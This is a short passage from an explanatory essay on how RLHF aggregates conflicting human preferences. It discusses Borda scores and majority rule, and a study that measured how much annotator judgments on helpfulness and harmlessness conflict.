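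Pooling does little harm where people mostly agree. A response that is everyone's favourite has the highest Borda score whichever pairs the developer samples, and it also wins under majority rule and the other alternatives. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more general defence, that RLHF respects majorities if each comparison has a single evaluator. But the majority on each pair is then one person's vote, and most people may have chosen differently.

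Developers can check how much the judgments in a dataset conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single score. They calculated the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden differences in how people judged them. The share was 89% for comparisons about helpfulness and 77% for comparisons about harmlessness. It fell to 53% when they mixed the two and relabelled half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. A low share is a sign that the choice of aggregation rule will matter, but it doesn't help developers decide which rule to use.
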